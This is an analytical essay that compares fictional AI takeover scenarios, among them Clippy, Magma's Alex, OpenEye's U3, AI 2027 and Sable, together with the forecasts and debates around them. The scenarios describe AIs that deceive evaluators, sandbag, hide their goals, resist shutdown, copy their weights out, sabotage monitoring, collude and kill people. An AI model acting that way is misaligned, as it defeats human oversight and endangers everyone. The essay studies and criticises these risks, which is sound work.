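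Several readers asked why the villain's story should have such an effect. A commenter called mlogan noted that HQU could equally have read about well-behaved AIs and taken itself for one. It could even have behaved well for a while and switched later, since the larger reward would still be available. Algon replied that HQU only has to see that Clippy's plan would raise its own reward, even if it isn't sure who it is. On this reading, the dialogue gives HQU a plan rather than a personality, so filling the internet with stories about friendly AIs, as Yitz suggested, would not help much. One nervous reader asked Gwern to keep the page away from programs that collect text from the web.

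### The links and the ending

Gwern added many links to the story, many of them to research papers, and hid them until the reader reaches the end. He hoped that people would take the technical language for nonsense the first time, then discover on rereading how much of it was real. A commenter, Jiro, called the result a "Gish gallop", the debating trick of making more arguments than an opponent can check. Rob Bensinger thought that was a wild accusation to make without examining any of the sources.

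Another commenter, LGS, did examine one of the links, which Gwern had used to support the idea that a network can learn to search ahead internally. It led to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. LGS objected that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the network is trained to predict what this search will recommend, so it might learn to do some searching itself. LGS wanted evidence, such as the network beating strong human players without the added search. The link therefore supports only the possibility that a network can learn to search, which is less than a reader might assume. Even a perfect set of links would only show that each kind of event can happen, while the story depends on all of them happening within a week or so.

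In the LessWrong discussion, PoignardAzur raised a different objection to the ending, arguing that robots are hard to manufacture and that people could shut down the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes. Gwern answered that Russia had spent about a decade trying to gain that kind of control over its own internet, that satellites would keep working, and that Clippy could also use nuclear war and plagues. PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy might kill everyone, but doubted that it would last long afterwards, because it would have to keep mines, power stations and chip supplies going with whatever robots existed on the day people died. Gwern answered that computers alone need much less electricity than a whole civilisation, which leaves time to solve the problem. This reply addresses the power supply, but not how Clippy would replace worn-out chips.

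### What Gwern argues and what he grants by luck

Gwern writes that a model as small as HQU had a low probability of making the breakthrough, and that this run "had a bit of luck". The need for luck weakens the scenario less than it might seem to, because firms run many experiments. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a jump, the chance of at least one in a thousand runs would be about 63%. But a thousand runs would also produce partial jumps and clumsy escapes, which would give people some warning. The story contains one earlier incident, FluttershAI, and people responded with a limit on computing that HQU stays under.

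Some of the apparent luck in the escape is carelessness. The live internet access, the badly set alarms and the missing auditor would have been the same on any other night. Gwern gives reasons for the first two that are believable for a firm that handles huge amounts of data and has never had a serious accident. These lapses are also easy to fix, so they are a poor basis for predicting what a more careful developer would experience.

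Clippy's later finds depend less on luck than they seem to. Gwern makes a good case that complex software contains so many undiscovered flaws that a sufficiently good searcher should find one somewhere. The secret supercomputer is a convenient find, with its 500 terabytes of memory set just below the reporting limit, but Clippy already has a billion other machines.

The story's weakest point is that no other model matches Clippy. Gwern mentions that MoogleBook's European division had already found, in work it would not publish for another two years, that jumps like HQU's can happen in a much wider range of models than anyone thought. He uses this to make HQU's jump more believable, but it also makes it more likely that other models have jumped, and in the story none has.

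## Magma and OpenEye: the AI that stays on its developer's machines

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Unlike Clippy, Alex doesn't have to get hold of computers before it can do much, because Magma buys them and puts Alex to work on them. Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that if companies scale up the usual way of training AI and take only the usual precautions, an AI takeover is more likely than not.

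She thought events would most likely go somewhat differently, with slower progress, specialised models dividing up the work, and companies continuing to train models already in use. But she put the chance of AI transforming science and technology within ten years at more than 5%, and thought that the sooner this happened, the more it would resemble the Magma scenario. She had also met machine-learning researchers who thought Magma's way of building AI more likely than she did but the danger much smaller, and the story lets her argue with them from their own assumptions.

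### How Magma trains Alex

Alex uses a computer as an office worker would, taking in an image of the screen and producing keystrokes. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people at their computers, perhaps from recordings of employees' laptops. The last and most important stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In this stage Alex solves maths problems, plays games, writes software and gives business advice. People judge most of the results, though the reward can also depend on a game score or whether a program works. In some games Alex could cheat without its opponent noticing, and Magma rewards it less for winning that way than for losing honestly.

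Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks". Developers were already using each of its ingredients in 2022. Magma uses them at a larger scale and on harder tasks.

She states three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build ever more powerful models, even past the point where those models could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method scales, so larger models and harder tasks eventually produce an AI that can do frontier research by itself. The third is that safety work is naive: Magma tries hard to stop everyday misbehaviour, such as prejudiced remarks or deleted code, but takes only obvious steps against a takeover.

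She treats the three assumptions differently. She doesn't defend the scaling assumption but considers it plausible enough to explore. She adopts the other two as a starting point, without claiming they are true, so that readers can see what extra precautions would have to achieve. She does fear that the racing assumption will prove accurate, because somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build such systems and everyone else will feel pressure to get there first. Careful companies would then have less time for safety work.

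### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Alex knows that it is a model in training. Its tasks include machine-learning research, it can read papers about systems like itself, and Magma wants it to understand its role as an assistant. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grading.

The people who evaluate Alex make some predictable mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. With modern evaluators, Alex might flatter them, play down a small failure, or improve the parts of a job they notice at the expense of the parts they don't. A model that was always honest would lose a little reward each time. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever looks best to its evaluators, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

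She doesn't claim that this does much harm in the laboratory, where Alex behaves no worse than many employees. But she argues that a good record fits several explanations. A model whose goal is to help people would pass Magma's tests, and so would one with other goals that recognizes passing is useful. Even a benevolent model would sometimes have to distort the truth a little to compete with less scrupulous models.

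The obvious remedies change which behaviour gets the most reward, but training still selects for getting reward. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex gets more reward by appealing to thoughtful people. If Magma stages opportunities to misbehave and punishes Alex for taking them, Alex benefits from working out which ones are staged. Cotra accepts that these tests would make Alex more cautious, but if Alex knows things about computers that nobody at Magma knows, it may find an opportunity that nobody could have staged. *Appendices*, her supplement to the essay, adds that software on Magma's servers produces and records the reward, so a security hole there could let Alex bypass the evaluators altogether.

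### What happens when Magma puts Alex to work

Magma then runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex in its data centre, connects them to the internet and sets them to work on chips, robots and better ways to train AI. Each copy thinks much faster than a person. Cotra supports this with a rough comparison between the brain and the A100, a leading AI chip in 2021. About ten A100s match her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ operations a second. Storing as much information as a brain, about 10¹⁴ bytes, takes roughly 1,000 A100s, so a model that large would run on about 100 times the brain's computing power.

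The copies of Alex improve the hardware and software they run on, so they become more numerous and more capable. Magma's researchers are soon in the position of someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries, and can no longer judge individual decisions. They instead reward Alex according to whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

At this point, Cotra argues, Alex could get more reward by seizing control. It can't get the maximum reward all the time while people are in charge, because training only works if better results get more reward. If it controlled the machines or the people that produce the reward, it could get the maximum permanently. Once its chance of success is high enough, trying to seize control has a higher expected reward than continuing to obey.

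The chance of success Alex needs before it attempts a takeover depends on what it wants. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points to Alex and a failed one is worth nothing. If Alex wants reward, obedience might be worth 80 points, so an attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80%. If Alex wants something its developers rarely provide, obedience may be worth only 10 points, and the threshold falls to 10%. If failure is worth -100 points instead of zero, the thresholds rise to 90% and 55%. Cotra expects a takeover attempt in both cases, but on these numbers Alex is much more dangerous if it wants something its developers rarely provide than if it only wants reward.

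Alex might also give itself away sooner. If Magma does catch a clumsy early attempt, she expects the company to punish Alex and carry on, which would teach Alex to wait. One reader doubted that Magma would get even this much warning, since Alex could lose everything by failing and would risk little by waiting a few months.

### Would training really produce Alex?

The LessWrong discussion of *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* has 94 comments, and the best objections are about how training affects a model's motives.

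Like a reader of "Clippy", the commenter TurnTrout doubted that rewarding a model would make it want reward. He pointed out neuroscientists know that stimulating certain parts of the brain is highly rewarding, yet they don't stimulate their own brains this way. Cotra replied that her claim was about behaviour. She argued that many different motives could lead a model to look for the highest-scoring action, and that training would favour any that did.

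Another commenter, Not Relevant, thought that a model would learn decent habits early, before it understood its situation, and that there would be little pressure to replace them because they would keep scoring well. Cotra answered that the pressure never stops, because a model could do slightly better on almost every complicated task by being a little less than candid. Not Relevant found this fairly convincing but still wondered whether training would replace the habits or only add some calculation on top of them. That seems the right question, because a model with mostly good habits and a tendency to flatter is very different from one that plans a coup.

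Peter McCluskey expected a model like Alex to care less about the distant future than Magma's managers do, because training for quick results is easier. The essay's set-up supports him, since Alex learns to maximise its reward only up to the end of the current task. Cotra replied that companies would naturally correct rewards when they learned more about how a piece of work had turned out, so even a model trained on hour-long tasks would learn to care about what people think of its work much later. Carl Shulman suggested that a model used to such corrections might worry that other AIs would take over without its help and lower its rewards afterwards.

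Ivan Vendrov argued that training changes a model in small steps, so the ability to deceive should appear gradually, giving developers a chance to catch it while it is still weak. The commenter dsj replied that attempts to deceive needn't appear gradually, because a model that can estimate its own chances might consider deceiving people, decide that it isn't good enough yet, and try only when it is. Vendrov said he would not stake humanity's future on his assumption.

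Cotra explains why this dispute may persist. If researchers train away each bad behaviour and stop finding new ones, optimists will conclude that the method works, while pessimists will say that a model playing the training game would look exactly the same. A reader called Shiroe found this close to despair. Cotra replied that the work wasn't hopeless, put her own probability of doom at about 25%, and said that most of the research still needed was experimental. She suggested training a model to pursue red things, then rewarding it for pursuing blue things, to see whether the first habit survives. If it did, she would find it more plausible that early honesty could survive too.

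### Why not just take the data centre?

One reader pointed out that Alex could control its reward by controlling Magma, or only the building where the rewards are stored, which would be far easier than subduing humanity and less likely to attract attention. The essay answers that Alex would have to defend the building against people who want it back. That is a good reason for Alex to want more power, but it assumes that people find out. A model that changed its own scores without being noticed might have good reason to leave the rest of the world alone.

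A commenter called greg asked why an AI so far above us would bother to take over, comparing it to God taking over from the ants. Cotra agreed that a very powerful AI might well leave the Earth alone, since it would give up little by doing so. She used "takeover" to mean the period before that, when people could still destroy the data centres and the AI would act to stop them. Ben Pace added that people might build a second AI to rival the first.

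Another reader found the deployment the least believable part, because executives at large technology companies were already terrified of the legal and public-relations risks of releasing open-ended models. This objection is much less convincing now that companies have released models that browse the web and run code. Still, Magma goes much further by handing over nearly all its research at once.

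### Magma again, with a bank robbery

Other writers also used Magma. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* uses it to work through possible safety plans and warns that "each individual story is unlikely to reflect reality". *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, a 2023 forum story, turns the general argument into events in five phases.

In the first phase, Magma trains a large language model on text for two months, then on coding, web browsing and following instructions. It also trains the model to find its own weaknesses, which makes the model very good at hacking and well informed about the controls around it. In the second phase, Magma trains the model to make money, first in a simulated economy and then as the operator of a real company, AI Test LLC. The model has internet access, and few people monitor it.

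The third phase begins when the model, trying out ways to earn more, robs a small Nigerian bank through its website. This pays better than anything it has done before, so training strengthens the behaviour. It moves on to several more banks, but Magma's monitoring limits how many web requests it can send. To get round the limit, it breaks into another firm's data centre in Montana and starts a copy of itself there. A second copy, in China, specialises in trading.

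About 20 hours after the first hack, Magma's engineers look into odd traffic and realise what has happened. Cutting the power to the original takes a couple of hours, and persuading the government to shut down the Montana site takes another eight. Ten hours later, about 40 hours after the first hack, investigators discover copies in Iran, Europe and China. The US government can't get the other governments to act, partly because the copies in China and Iran have offered to help weaken the United States. Two weeks into the crisis, the most capable system can design robots to replace human workers. It eventually kills everyone so that nobody can interfere with the balance of AI Test's bank account.

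Unlike Alex, this model leaves its developer's machines early, while people can still stop it. The story's author concludes from this that copying the weights to another data centre is a crucial step in nearly any takeover by models at roughly human level. Securing the weights against the model itself could therefore be an extremely promising defence, if it can be done.

Securing the model's weights is probably the most useful idea in the story, and the plot supports it, since without the copies Magma would have ended the affair by switching off one model. Oddly, the story doesn't explain how the copying happens. Magma's monitoring is strict enough to limit web requests, yet an enormous file apparently crosses the same network without anyone noticing. Securing the weights would not have stopped Alex, though, because it takes over from inside Magma's data centre.

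The main critic in the comments, who was extremely sceptical of takeover by language models, concentrated on the second phase. The critic argued that researchers struggle to simulate the world well enough to teach a robot with six motors to walk, and that a simulated company would have to include customers, competitors and much of the rest of the world. The critic also thought that no one would move a model from a simulation to the real economy without watching it closely, probably with help from other models. A defender of the story replied that language models have learned from such varied material that they should need less exact simulations than robots do. The defender had also heard from machine-learning engineers that they sometimes leave a training run unattended for a day.

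The critic has the stronger argument about running a company, which is much harder than writing code. But the plot works even if the model can't run a company well, as long as it is rewarded for results and discovers that it can get them by stealing.

### OpenEye and U3

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), the AI takes both routes, in the opposite order from the bank robber. The story begins in early 2025 and covers about two years. Clymer says it is not a prediction.

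OpenEye's early models can operate a computer, and they improve quickly. The company uses them in a loop of self-improvement to train a much more powerful successor, U3, which soon takes over the company's research and development. Some people worry that U3 may not share their aims and that nobody can read its reasoning, but competition with other companies and countries is so intense that these worries have little effect.

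U3 has developed goals of its own, which it hides by acting cooperative. Its work makes it more capable until it far exceeds human ability. It then secretly takes control of OpenEye's computers and sabotages the measures meant to keep it safe. It also spreads beyond the company, to rival countries and to networks that no government controls. By the time it attacks, switching off OpenEye's data centres would no longer stop it.

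U3 first uses false intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases. Because it has prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited human helpers, it rebuilds faster than what remains of the world's governments. The few survivors live in enclosures that U3 manages. *AI 2027*, published the same year, describes similar events inside the company.

The order of events makes U3's conspiracy more plausible than that of the model that robbed the Nigerian bank. U3 does nothing openly hostile while its developer can still stop it, and meanwhile the company keeps giving it better hardware. But U3 has to keep up its deception for much longer, satisfying the people who work with it every day, whereas the bank robber needs only one unsupervised night.

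Clymer takes as given most of what Cotra argues for, and he narrates the part that she assumes.

| Step | Cotra | Clymer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race to build stronger models | Assumes it, with some reasons | Takes it as given |
| Training produces an AI that can do frontier research | Assumes it | Takes it as given |
| The company takes too few precautions | Assumes it without claiming it is true | Takes it as given, with competition as the cause |
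| The model only appears to share the company's aims | Argues for it | Takes it as given |
| It seeks control when it has the chance | Argues for it | Takes it as given |
| It wins | Assumes it | Tells it step by step |

The strengths of one work therefore don't support the other. The plausibility of U3's campaign doesn't show whether training would produce a model that wants to wage one. Cotra's argument about motives, even if all of it is right, gives no reason to expect that particular war or those diseases.

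Both stories also give one model a long lead over anything that might check its work. U3 is vastly more powerful than OpenEye's earlier models, and Alex arrives in a world that AI has not yet changed much. Cotra thinks a more realistic story would end the same way, but names this lead as the most important possible exception. If other models were nearly as intelligent as Alex, Magma might use them to supervise it, possibly better than people can. She thinks this would be far from easy and isn't sure there would be time, since models too clever to control might soon follow the ones clever enough to help.

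## AI 2027: a forecast centred on one leading laboratory

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, stands for whichever American laboratory turns out to be ahead. AI Futures Project invented it to avoid singling out a real firm, and placed its competitors three to nine months behind. The scenario, published in April 2025, runs roughly month by month from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be plotting against the company. Each decision leads to a different ending. In one, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, a small group of people stays in charge.

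*AI 2027* has a similar set-up to the Magma scenario, in which an AI does its developer's research on its developer's machines. It adds dates and quantities, so readers can check its early predictions against events.

### A company that automates its own research

OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, hoping each will speed up work on the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies about half of normal AI progress and continues at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about 5.5 times as fast as normal, the average of 10 and 1.

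| Date in the story | Model | Progress multiplier | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-defined coding problems, does badly at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better than any human, in 200,000 copies |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Does most of the research, in 250,000 copies |
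| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Does AI research better than any human, in 300,000 copies |

In March 2027, the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, yet the multiplier only rises from 3 to 4. Coding no longer limits the company's progress, but experiments still need computing power, and people are still better than Agent-3 at judging which experiments are worth running. By June, OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running the copies and 25% on their experiments.

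The team also expects diminishing returns. If ordinary research would hit its limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would hit them in 18 to 37 days.

In August 2027, OpenBrain leads its American competitors and owns 20% of the world's computing power for AI. All American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and only company insiders, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean public release, so the institute learns nothing about models used only inside the company.

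### What China gets by stealing Agent-2

In February 2027, Chinese spies and military hackers use an OpenBrain employee's login to steal Agent-2's weights. DeepCent, China's leading AI company, then runs the model. The thieves take about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers, slowly enough that no server shows a large spike in traffic. The operation takes less than two hours. If all 25 servers sent data at once at the maximum rate AI 2027 gives, they would use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors traffic detects something odd, but too late to stop the theft.

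People carry out this exfiltration, although Agent-2, which never tries to escape, might have managed something similar alone. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 got out, it could probably break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, at least for a while.

The stolen file helps DeepCent less than one might expect. By August, DeepCent has a progress multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips. The theft matters more for its effect on the Americans, who from then on meet every proposal for a pause with the objection that China is two months behind.

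### How Agent-4 goes wrong and gets caught

In March 2027, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning only in words. An ordinary language model can carry a long chain of thought forward only by writing it down, one word or part of a word at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 such pieces, each piece holds about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). Agent-3 instead passes itself long lists of numbers, which can hold over 1,000 times as much, and the company's researchers can no longer read its reasoning.

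The outcome depends heavily on this change. When the team wrote the scenario, they knew of no leading company using the method in its best models, and they guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. They accept that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story will have been too pessimistic.

The models' motives go wrong for much the same reason as Alex's, since training rewards honesty only where somebody can check the answer. The team guesses that Agent-2 would be mostly aligned and that Agent-3 would try to look good without plotting anything. Agent-4 does plot, and although its individual copies don't mind being switched off, which happens to them all the time, the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as a human organisation might.

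Unlike Magma, OpenBrain gets a fairly clear warning. Adding random noise to a model should make its work worse, but when Agent-3 adds noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment research, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. The company's probes, which are detectors trained to recognise patterns inside a model that go with bad behaviour, also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The probes have raised false alarms before, though, so none of this is proof.

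The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, which by now runs the company's cybersecurity, but executives don't want to lose the lead over DeepCent. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes to retrain Agent-4, monitor it better, and carry on at almost full speed.

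### The race ending

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs without changing the model's goals. Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, and it builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations and claims that the subject is too hard for them.

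After this, the AI gains power mostly because people give it more work. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-4 cooperates with it and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring. Agent-5 has read the company's messages, so it can predict what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee. The committee soon lets it improve power plants, develop products, lobby the government and help with military research. By December, senior politicians and commanders talk to it for hours a day.

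OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. The model still needs permission for major decisions and nearly always gets it. It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AIs direct the building of factories, and by the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People think Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of further building, Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons.

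Agent-5 never has to flee. In December 2027 it could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to wait. The delay also answers the objection to "Clippy" about who would run the mines and power stations, because Consensus-1 acts only once it has a robot economy.

AI 2027 argues that its plot would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because many powerful people already want to believe that it is safe. That seems right about the committee, which has voted to carry on and wants that decision to have been correct, but it is harder to accept for the whole country. In October 2027, a fifth of Americans name AI as the most important problem and many legislators want to stop it. By the holidays, politics is friendlier and the mood is optimistic. The only explanation given is that Agent-5's products and advice are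 so good, and the story doesn't show how opponents with subpoenas in hand came to drop the matter within about two months.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes 6–4 the other way, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts, so the copies have to message each other in English. Outside experts join the safety team and question several isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier research. The copies can't agree on a story and contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

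Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people would see any plotting in its written reasoning. The researchers use it to try out training methods, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Two models later, in April, they have a superintelligence.

OpenBrain loses its lead over China because of the slower pace. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five largest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, so the ending in which people survive concentrates AI in one company even more than the other ending does. A committee of ten to twenty executives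 and officials controls the consolidated project. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this kind of rule "technofeudalism".

This ending also relies on trust in AI, but at a later stage. Nobody can follow the work by the time Safer-4 arrives, and AIs have written most of the safety case and the tests. People survive because Safer-2 really was aligned, after about three months of work on a problem nobody had solved before. *AI 202X*, a later scenario on LessWrong, quotes the team conceding that the ending makes "optimistic" technical assumptions.

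*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending as a plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 the AI 2027 team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, making the laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The last proposal is nearly the opposite of what the President does in the slowdown ending.

### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and kept asking what would follow until they reached an ending, which they hadn't chosen beforehand. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and the other to show how people might keep control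 from the same starting point.

The AI 2027 team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis by playing governments, companies and AIs, and got comments on drafts from over 100 people. The exercises are a decent way to find out whether an official in a given position would do what the scenario describes. They are less useful for predicting an AI that is cleverer than every participant, which the team compares to guessing the moves of a far stronger chess player.

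The scenario has five research appendices, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. They mostly concern events before the committee votes.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Computing power and AI abilities grow through 2026 | Extrapolated trends, which the team considers its firmest ground |
| An AI codes better than any human by early 2027 | Timelines appendix, disputed |
| That AI leads to superintelligence within a year | Takeoff appendix, with wide uncertainty |
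| China steals the weights | Security appendix |
| Agent-4 becomes misaligned and hides it | Goals appendix, which sets out several possibilities |
| The committee, the government and the army keep trusting the AI | Arguments in the story and the tabletop exercises |
| A robot economy doubles in about a year | A short argument beside the story, from wartime production and car factories |
| The American and Chinese AIs cooperate against people | A short argument about how such AIs could enforce a deal |

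During 2027 in the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at everything. The team thinks this takeoff could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. At the slow end, the committee would have years to examine Agent-4 instead of a few tense meetings, and most of the plot after September would have to change.

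AI 2027 has no appendix for the steps in which the AI gains its power, though some of those steps have real arguments behind them. The charts cover how soon an Agent-4 might exist, and hardly cover what it would do with the Pentagon.

### The curve behind the date

The timelines appendix drew the most detailed criticism. One of its two methods starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The method assumes that this horizon was 15 minutes at the start of 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months at first, then estimates when it will be long enough for an AI to replace the best human coders. Lifland set that threshold at ten years of work.

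The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to steady doubling of the time horizon, and about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. The infinite series sums to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, and at that point the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value.

The starting point therefore hardly matters. If ten years of work is 20,000 hours, getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. Starting from 15 billionths of a second takes about 52 doublings, but just under 45 months. Starting 60 billion times lower thus adds only eight months. With steady doubling, it would add more than 13 years.

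In 2025, a computational physicist who went through the team's code raised many objections, including that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure without allowing for any uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. He also thought their reasons for it were weak. For example, they had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He replied that this might well be false for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

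He did think METR's study was decent work, and he allowed that a curve that goes to infinity can still be a fair approximation over a short period. The team also argued that a superhuman AI should be able to handle tasks of any length, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. This is a good reason to expect a curve of that kind, but it doesn't show when the bend comes or how sharp it is.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with its general approach but accepted several points, withdrew one of the arguments, and changed the model. In July 2025, AI Futures Project added a note that its updates had moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. Lifland had never fully trusted the original model, which gave a median of December 2028, and had moved his own estimate to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August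 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more right.

Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027, according to the scenario's announcement on Astral Codex Ten. The team kept 2027, which was still his single most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

### How the forecast has scored

The team has graded its predictions more than once. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared 15 quantitative predictions with what had happened, and concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 gave 75%, but the team preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which gave that subject too much weight in the average. At 65%, the rapid progress that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower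 growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 did well. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents caught on faster than personal assistants. Some predictions were too easy to earn much credit, as the team said of its description of how companies train models to follow written rules. The team had also predicted no more unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but it was unsure how to count the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", since users had partly provoked it.

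The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's reasons included faster growth in METR's time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents.

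By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had dropped some older predictions and changed how it judged the effect of AI on research. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The team also marked some predictions as failures. The scenario has the Chinese government merging its AI companies in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and AI became less of a public issue than predicted in the survey the team was tracking. OpenBrain's security also looks too strong. By this point in the story, it can protect against major criminal groups and disloyal employees, while the team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't yet keep out current AI agents.

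In the same update, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates. One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. He estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

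The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody knows well. An internal survey at Anthropic gave a factor of 4, which would cut the wait to about 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, was 1.04, which would stretch it to nearly four years. The team says it may have unconsciously picked values that fit its existing beliefs, so the agreement between the three methods is only modest evidence.

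### Pace and the later steps

A high score on pace makes it more likely that something like Agent-4 will exist soon, but it is very little evidence about whether such a model would plot. Until about September 2027 in the story's calendar, chips, revenue and test results would look much the same whether advanced models turned against their developers or did as they were told, so they give little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

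A reader made a similar complaint in a comment on the team's first grading, writing that benchmarks and revenue get careful scores but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. This is a little too strong, since parts of the story between now and the committee vote can be checked. People outside the laboratories could learn whether leading models still reason in readable English, whether companies keep their best models to themselves, and whether they put those models in charge of company security. Each of these affects how easily the later events could happen, but has little to do with the pace score.

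The team had expected OpenBrain to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the first grading showed a gap of zero to two months between the top American companies. This matters for the takeover because in the story, a Chinese competitor two months behind is enough to stop OpenBrain from pausing. With several American companies that close, the pressure not to pause would be even greater, but Agent-4 would also have had near equals in other companies' data centres, which does not happen in the story.

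## Sable: a model that spreads through its developer's customers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), the fictional developer Galvanic sells its new model, Sable, to other companies within days of the model's first big test, and the takeover starts on the customers' networks. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company for most of the story. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs. They want an international ban on building superintelligence. In Part I they argue that an AI much smarter than people would have goals nobody chose, and would kill everyone while pursuing them. In Part II they turn this argument into a story.

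### One night on 200,000 GPUs

Just after training Sable, Galvanic gives it a batch of hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved since it was proposed in 1859. Sable works on them overnight for 16 hours, on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models).

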